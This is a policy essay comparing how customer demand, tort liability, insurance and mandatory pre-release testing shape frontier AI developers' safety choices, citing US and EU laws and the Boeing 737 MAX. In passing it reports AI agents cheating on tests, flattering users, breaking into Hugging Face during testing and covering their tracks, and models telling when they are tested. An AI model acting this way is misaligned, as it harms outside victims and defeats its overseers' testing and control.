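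Developers had also reduced cheating before the tracker existed. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models, with cheating rates of 8.0% to 19.5%, did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customer demand could explain this, but so could the developers' own wish for safer models. A better test would be whether sales of the worst models now fall relative to those of similarly priced models that scored well.

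Public testing may need government help to cover more failures. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most restrictions on releasing AI, but in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they list transparency and auditing requirements among the measures that both sides of the debate support. They add that the US federal government had not yet taken concrete action on them.

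### Investors who want faster progress

Investors may want new models sooner than customers need them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars and face pressure to justify them with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Frontier developers have to earn a profit on that investment and keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper to run.

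Axios describes business adoption as a key metric for investors, so a developer that drives businesses away with unreliable products will also disappoint its investors. Investors and customers differ over improvements that do not soon show up in sales. The accounts never show the disasters that careful testing prevented, whereas a new model's scores are public on launch day.

Customers also have reasons to want fewer new models. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running because an upgrade could break a working agent. For those teams, faster releases meant more work and more chances of failure.

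The evidence that investors make developers less careful is mostly the opinions of critics and insiders, and investor pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Mills' article appeared, even though the company was preparing to sell shares. A company about to sell shares might also be especially afraid of a scandal.

### Which failures lose customers

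Nobody has measured how many sales developers lose to each kind of failure, so the ratings below are rough judgements. They assume customers can switch to another product.

| Type of failure | Likely loss of sales | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious damage to the customer's own work, such as a deleted database | Strong | The customer sees the damage, pays for it and knows which product caused it |
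| Leaked data or wrong answers to the customer's own clients | Strong, but late | Companies withdraw the agent after the harm has happened |
| Frequent outages | Moderate | Customers may tolerate them if the product does better work |
| Cheating and unreported problems | Weak, or moderate where independent tests are public | The work can look finished, and cheating can raise a model's scores |
| Faults that appear only when agents work together | Weak | Trials of single agents miss them |
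| Flattery and manipulation | Weak, and sometimes a gain in sales | Users may enjoy the behaviour or not notice it |
| Harm to outsiders | Weak | The victims are not the ones choosing the product |
| Accidents during testing and internal deployment | Very weak | There may be no product to reject, and the public may never find out |
| Rare disasters | Very weak until one happens | Buyers cannot compare the risks, and the harm can far exceed what any of them could lose |

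## How liability changes developers' choices

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to someone else, gives a developer a financial reason to protect people who never chose its product. When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, her family could sue even though she had not chosen to use the car. Uber settled with her husband and daughter within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. The more of the harm a developer expects to pay for, the stronger its financial reason to prevent it.

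### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Victims usually rely on tort law, which lets people claim compensation from someone with whom they have no contract.

Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the harm. American judges sometimes consider it careless to leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it prevents on average.

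Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates this in *Your AI Breaks It?* with a person hit by rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a person bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and create large risks for others even when done carefully.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In American cases about a product's design, this often means showing that a safer design was practical, which brings the rule close to negligence.

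### A $20 million test

Suppose extra testing would cost a developer $20 million, including the cost of delay, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. On average, the testing prevents $100 million of harm, five times its cost. But the developer compares the $20 million only with the share of that harm it would have to pay for. If it bears 10% of the harm, testing saves it $10 million on average, so it skips the testing. Testing saves the developer money only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

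| Harm the developer pays for | Expected cost if it skips the test | Expected cost if it runs the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | Skip |
| 10% | $20 million | $30 million | Skip |
| 30% | $60 million | $50 million | Run |
| All of it (strict liability) | $200 million | $120 million | Run |
| All of it, but only if it skipped the test (negligence) | $200 million | $20 million | Run |

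If courts were perfectly informed, the developer would run the test under either negligence or strict liability. The test saves the developer more under negligence, because running it removes all liability. But the developer then has no reason to look for a better test, even though a 1% chance of an accident remains. Under strict liability, it still expects to pay $100 million after running the test, so a method that halved the remaining danger would be worth $50 million to it.

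Negligence is also harder for courts to apply, because a judge or jury has to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. That is difficult when researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model is misaligned. If no company runs a particular test, a jury may not think a developer was careless to skip it.

Competition can make testing more expensive. Suppose $12 million of a test's $20 million cost is sales lost to a competitor that releases sooner. Liability has to outweigh the full $20 million for each company, because either could win those sales by skipping the test. Once it does, both companies test, neither loses sales to the other, and the test costs each of them only $8 million. A liability rule that applies to every competitor therefore also removes the competitive disadvantage of testing. It works less well if one competitor is abroad and has no assets that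 a court could seize.

### Why developers pay for only part of the harm

A company cannot pay more than it has. In the example, a developer with assets of $1 billion would pay for only 10% of the harm and skips the test, while one with $3 billion would pay for 30% and runs it. OpenAI and Anthropic are valuable enough that they could probably raise the full $10 billion. For them, this limit matters mainly in disasters that cost trillions or leave no one able to sue. A rich company could also try to limit its liability by placing risky work in a small subsidiary.

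Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the business that built a product on it, and the user who gave it a task, and each can blame the others. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful their developers have to be.

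A developer that skipped the $20 million test could still defeat a negligence claim, because the test would have prevented only half of the accidents. An American victim usually has to show that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. A victim with only these figures could show a probability of exactly 50%, and would lose. Evidence that the test would have exposed the particular fault could save the claim, but most of that evidence is in the developer's records.

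Judgments also come late. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old standing beside a parked car in Florida. A federal jury decided her family's case in August 2025, more than six years later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in six years is worth about 56 cents today. Discounting alone would reduce a 30% share to about 17%, so the developer in the example would skip the test. Courts can add interest to make up for the delay, but managers who expect the AI race to be over within six years may give the judgment hardly any weight.

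The effects of these weaknesses multiply. A developer that is liable for all the harm, but expects victims to win half the time and collect after six years, in effect bears 28% of the harm and still runs the test. If half of the victims also never sue, its share falls to 14% and it skips the test.

Liability can discourage testing. Victims' lawyers can demand a company's internal records, so a test that reveals a danger may later help prove that the company knew about it. A manager might therefore skip the test or tell staff not to write down the results. The incentive to do this is strongest where liability depends on recklessness, which generally means ignoring a known, serious risk. It is weaker under strict liability, because ignorance is no defence, though embarrassing documents can still make a settlement more expensive.

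### Weil's proposal for uninsurable catastrophes

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil proposes a form of liability designed to deal with several of these problems. He argues that current US law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. He would apply strict liability to harm from advanced AI and make punitive damages easier to obtain.

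Courts normally award punitive damages to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so ordinary damages would never make a developer pay for that risk. He would therefore have courts charge developers for it through punitive damages when a smaller, related accident leads to a lawsuit.

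A simplified version of the calculation uses *q* for the chance of a catastrophe, *H* for the harm it would do and *p* for the chance of the smaller accident. The average catastrophic harm is *qH*. If the court adds a penalty of

*D* = *qH*/*p*

whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay *pD*, which equals *qH*. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe is one in a million, and the chance of the smaller accident is 1%. The average catastrophic harm is $10 million, so the penalty is $1 billion. A safety measure that halves both chances saves the developer $5 million in expected penalties, which is also the average catastrophic harm it prevents.

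But a measure that halves only the chance of the smaller accident saves the developer the same $5 million. Weil concedes that companies might prevent such "warning shots" without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore base the penalty heavily on how much preventing the smaller accident would also reduce that risk. An agent that escaped from a test environment might then cost its developer far more than a chatbot that misquoted a refund policy, even if the immediate damage were the same.

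Courts would have to estimate that connection as well as the chance of catastrophe, and experts disagree about the chance by far more than a factor of ten. If a jury estimated the chance at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the penalty in the example would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. The US Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, a $1 billion penalty would be 200 times the compensation. A developer would certainly appeal, although the court did not set an absolute limit and Weil's penalties have a different purpose from the ones it considered.

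Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

Liability has an advantage over detailed rules because it lets each developer find the cheapest way to prevent harm. But this advantage depends on the developer expecting to pay for the harm it causes. For catastrophes, that expectation would depend on penalties that nobody knows how to calculate and that an appeal court might reduce. Weil says most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt either the catastrophic risk or the proposals' political feasibility, but the difficulty of calculating penalties remains even for someone who accepts both.

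### What insurance adds

Insurance can make up for some of liability's weaknesses. An insurer may be able to pay when a developer cannot, and it charges a premium now for a judgment that may be years away. It can also inspect the developer and demand precautions. Weil's framework now includes compulsory liability insurance that rises with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

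Suppose an insurer covers the whole $10 billion accident and charges a premium equal to the average loss. The premium is $200 million without the extra testing and $100 million with it, so spending $20 million on testing saves the developer $100 million in premiums. But if the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has tested, it charges the same premium either way. The developer then has less reason to test than it would without insurance, because the insurer will pay for the accident.

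Insurers also need data to set a price, and they have records of millions of car crashes but none of an AI catastrophe. One car crash rarely causes another, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

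Some companies have started to sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, so customers have to show how their agents behave before they can get cover.

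These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers have found insurance harder to get. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the damage from a $10 billion accident.

Insurance exclusions may still encourage care. A business that loses its cover has to pay for an AI agent's mistakes itself, so it has more reason to insist on a reliable model or a contract that makes the developer pay. But people harmed by small businesses with neither insurance nor much money may not be fully compensated.

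### European law from December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. Member states must apply its rules from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market or enter use on or after that date. A model already on sale before then generally stays under the 1985 directive.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove. Once a victim has a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.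 The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

The manufacturer remains responsible for faults in software updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. This rule suits AI models, which developers often change after release. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product first went on sale, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

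A company escapes liability if it proves that the defect was impossible to discover given the state of science at the time. This defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing from avoiding an available test. But it could protect a developer whose model had a fault that no existing test would reveal, and such faults are more likely when a model can tell that it is being tested. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

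The larger gaps are in who can claim and for what. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that they do not use professionally. A business cannot claim if an agent deletes its database, and neither could a company in Hugging Face's position after OpenAI's agents broke in. A company is also not liable if it never put the product on the EU market or into use there, so an accident during a test in California would probably fall outside these rules.

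In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depend on each country's law. The incidents of 2026 have revived the subject. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including who is responsible for harm during testing and before a product goes on sale.

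### American cases

In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly rely on state tort law. The Tesla case is the clearest sign that these lawsuits can be expensive for a company. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone when the car hit Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, who was seriously injured. The jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, but it also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. Neither victim was a Tesla customer, so the verdict held the company liable for the kind of harm that customers have little reason to prevent.

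Lawsuits over chatbots have raised the question of whether software is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. Adam Raine's parents have made similar product liability claims against OpenAI, and also allege that it hurried its testing.

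Settlements like Garcia's and Uber's compensate families but leave the law unclear, so a developer deciding how much to spend on testing has to guess how a court would rule.

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that it would be more effective than new rules. On 9 October, a new White House task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, but it did not say what would happen if they failed to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough.

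Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing the previous week, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He thought civil courts could hold AI companies accountable under flexible state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. But he pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

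### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress disagree about whether a developer should be liable only if it did something wrong. At a hearing, Senator Josh Hawley presented a plan that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill with civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. A recklessness standard would cover the worst conduct, but a developer that had never run the relevant test could argue that it did not know of the danger.

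The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, comes closest to a rule about accidents. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer would therefore be liable if its agent escaped and broke into another company's systems, even if the model was not yet on sale. The bill would not obviously cover customers, who would still depend on their contracts and other law. Lawyers would also argue about which actions were "unintended", for example if a developer told an agent to win a hacking exercise and the agent attacked a real website to do it.

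The act includes safety standards, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it also includes civil penalties, which go to the government and not to victims.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act has a similar aim and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The older AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in September 2025, would let people bring product liability claims against developers and deployers under federal law. It would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, and it has a section against unconscionable limits on liability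 in contracts.

The Office of Senator Lummis' *RISE Act* would instead give developers immunity from civil claims over certain errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about how they designed and instructed their models. The disclosure requirement would encourage openness, and a doctor may be well placed to catch a model's mistake. But the immunity would remove part of the developer's financial reason to prevent that mistake.

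### Which accidents liability can reach

Liability should work best when an identifiable product injures someone, the company can afford to pay for the damage, and a record shows what happened. A crash involving a self-driving car meets all of these conditions. Yet Uber, which could already be sued in Arizona in 2018, cut its crews to one operator and ran its cars without Volvo's emergency braking. Its managers may have thought the likely payment for one death was small compared with the value of testing faster, or they may have underestimated the danger. Liability changes how much a company pays for an accident, but a company that underestimates the chance of one will still spend too little on preventing it.

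Clearer law could help most with break-ins by AI agents. Customers do little to prevent these during testing, but the victims are often companies with lawyers and computer logs, and the losses so far have been far smaller than a frontier developer's assets. What's mainly missing is a clear rule on who pays for the losses. Such a rule would give developers a reason to check whether their test environments were really sealed, which costs little compared with a lawsuit.

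Liability gives developers a much weaker motive to prevent harm that is spread thinly or hard to trace. A person slowly led into bad decisions by a flattering chatbot may never think of suing, and a business may never learn that an AI agent caused the faults in its software. Class actions, in which many people sue together, help only once somebody has noticed the pattern.

Liability cannot give a developer the full motive to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurers. Weil's penalties could restore part of that motive if smaller accidents came first, but a developer whose first serious accident was the catastrophe would never have paid them. Preventing that kind of accident requires measures that apply before the harm happens, such as testing duties or licensing.

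Strict liability gives a developer a reason to test its model, but testing won't help if no available test can reveal the fault. The developer can still pay for research into better tests, release the model to fewer users, or delay the release.

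## Rules that require testing before release

A law can require developers to test a model before releasing it, whether or not they expect anyone to sue. This duty applies before any harm occurs. Because it also applies to every competitor at once, it changes what each developer gains by skipping the tests.

### How a common duty changes the choice

Suppose two developers would each earn $100 million from their next model. Thorough testing costs $5 million. A developer that skips testing expects to lose $10 million to accidents, but if only one developer skips it, that developer releases first and takes $20 million of the other's profit.

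| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $95 million | $75 million |
| Developer skips | $110 million | $90 million |

Skipping pays $15 million more whatever the rival does. Both therefore skip and earn $90 million, although each would earn $95 million if both tested. Now suppose a regulator catches a fraction *d* of the developers that skip, and fines each of them *F*. Skipping no longer pays if

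*dF* > $15 million

If the regulator catches half of them, the fine has to exceed $30 million. Both developers then test, and neither takes sales from the other.

The same reasoning applies to every part of testing that the law leaves to developers. If they must test but can choose for how long, one that tests for a week will release before one that tests for a month, so developers will still compete by shortening their tests.

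### What the duty has to settle

The law has to specify which version of the model needs testing. Otherwise a developer can test an early checkpoint and keep training, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a checkpoint of GPT-4.5. A rule could require developers to repeat a sample of the tests on the final version and after each later change that might affect the results. Someone also has to decide which changes those are, and if the developer decides, it can avoid retesting by calling a change minor.

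A minimum testing period, such as 30 days, is easy to check, but a small team could spend those days running very few tests. A rule could instead require a set number of successful test runs, such as 3,000, which a developer with better automation could finish sooner. Experts would still need time to look for faults that standard tests don't cover, so a good rule would probably set both a minimum number of runs and a minimum period for open-ended testing.

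Who chooses the evaluator matters because a developer can shop around for a favorable report. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 70% chance of finding a certain fault, and so a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer privately hires three and submits only the cleanest report, the chance that at least one report misses the fault rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the evaluator or requiring the developer to hand over every report.

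A large experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

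Even an honest evaluator needs enough access to test a model well. If a rule guaranteed only the access an ordinary customer has, a developer could comply by passing a weak test. Evaluators may need to test the model with its safeguards switched off, read its chain of thought, fine-tune it and see records of how the developer's own staff use it.

A law that requires testing must give someone the power to stop a release and specify what happens if the tests are not finished in time. Suppose an agency can test two models at once and needs 30 days for each, so it finishes about 24 a year. If developers submit 50 models a year and may release each one after 30 days, tested or not, about 26 will reach the public without a government test. If developers must wait for the test, the backlog will grow by about 26 models a year, delaying even safe ones.

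The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes one proposed framework. The framework's testing requirement would bind only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, has capacity. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

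### Current rules in Europe, California and New York

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. This is a weaker requirement than passing a test.

The EU AI Act goes furthest of the three laws compared here. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes such risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them fail, and reduce the risks they find. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2025 and allowed the European Commission to fine developers for breaches from 2 August 2026.

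The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets out more specific requirements. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they cannot find anyone qualified. They must report to the Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on sale, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The model does not need approval before release, but the Commission can test it and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

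California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to keep commitments they write themselves. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A framework that promised one day of testing would therefore create a duty to test for one day. By the time the developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. But the framework sets out how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new report. A developer can also weaken its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, by which time the model may be on sale.

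New York's RAISE Act is similar but somewhat stricter. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the law was final, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the state's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without a new law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes has introduced a bill that would require the department to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

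| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role | Not required |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No specific power | No specific power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

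The New York figures come from PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, while a 3% fine would cost it $1.5 billion. In the example of the two developers, skipping the tests would still be $12 million more profitable than testing even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined $3 million. Fear of bad publicity may do more than the state fines to make large companies comply.

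### Federal review without a published rule

The US government has recently blocked models even though no law requires testing. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their models. An article in Just Security points out that the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing but creates a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability. The same month, the administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing".

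Unlike the state laws, this arrangement gives the government the power to stop a release. But it does not give developers a common duty. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that by October the administration had still not published the framework or made clear which models it covers. A company that doesn't know which tests its rivals must pass cannot count on them doing the same ones. Six companies have since promised the administration that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these promises are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

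### Three bills and Amodei's outline

Congress has three main proposals before it, and none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The oldest of the three proposals is the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which required independent audits and incident reports and put heavier duties on larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft.

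Anthropic's Dario Amodei has come to support stronger rules over the year. In June he called for mandatory testing for the dangers of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls for evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training.

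| | Who tests | What the model must satisfy | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Release of any covered model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards | Release of unacceptably dangerous models |
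| Amodei's November outline | Outside testers, and evaluators inside companies | Mandatory risk assessments | Risky training |

The details of the bills come from Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would send government staff to evaluate models, so a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues see the act's main weakness as the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect. If METR's current trend continued that long, models' time horizons would double five times, from 27 hours to about 860, or roughly five months of full-time work. A standard written for today's models could therefore be out of date by the time it applied. However, the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs also describes the act as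 a minimum that states may exceed.

None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the summer that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought overriding the states would make it do more harm than good.

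Amodei also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. On METR's trend, a rival that ignored the wait would gain a lead of roughly 46% to 77% in time horizon. Few companies would wait if their rivals did not, so this proposal especially depends on a rule that binds them all.

### Models that developers use but do not release

A duty that starts at public release comes too late to prevent accidents during a company's own tests, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says that models inside AI companies often have not gone through much safety testing and run without safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the Hugging Face test. Chan also suspects that published evaluations have not represented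 the conditions in which companies used the models.

The gap in SB 53 comes from its definition of "deploy", which is to make a model available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could therefore use a model to write its code and run its experiments for a year without publishing anything about the model. It would still have to cover internal use in its framework and send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

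The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the model had deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Chan's colleague Sam Manning told reporters that the agents had tried to cover their tracks, so lawyers could argue for or against treating the break-in as reportable.

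The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses.

Requiring tests only before release may encourage companies to keep models internal for longer. If releasing a model triggers a month of tests but using it internally for research triggers none, a developer can get much of the model's value straight away and put off the tests. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by requiring government tests before internal deployment too.

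The tests themselves would still carry risk, because the first test is run on an untested model. The law therefore also needs rules for isolating a model while people examine it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment rules to the bill after the Hugging Face incident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

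Aircraft makers have long had to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a plane. The Boeing 737 MAX met that requirement, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other.

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, placed a huge order with Airbus the following July. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but within weeks it committed to putting larger engines on the 737, because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

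Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required such training. Boeing persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and many pilots did not know the software existed.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the plane's tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still used the smaller figure. Testing an early checkpoint of an AI model creates the same problem. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. In October 2018, a false reading led it to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane repeatedly until the plane crashed, and the same thing happened to an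 Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Boeing knew this but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly.

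Airbus and Boeing had to follow the same law, but they still competed over how to satisfy it. Boeing gained by keeping its new plane officially similar to the old one, because a larger difference would have required more training. AI developers would have the same motive to call a new model a minor update. The FAA could have refused to treat Boeing's planes as similar, but it needed its own experts to know when to refuse. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the planes' lifetime. The agency warned pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

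In December 2020 Congress passed a law that makes manufacturers disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA more control over the employees who certify planes on its behalf, and limits how much the agency can delegate certification of new critical features. Even after these reforms, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not put back four bolts during production.

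Regulation can work even when companies compete or do some of the certification themselves. The FAA had delegated such work for decades while flying became extraordinarily safe. But aviation regulators could rely on investigators who recovered flight recorders and published what went wrong, and on a mature science of how planes fail. An AI regulator would start with much less investigative capacity and scientific knowledge, so delegating certification to developers would be riskier.

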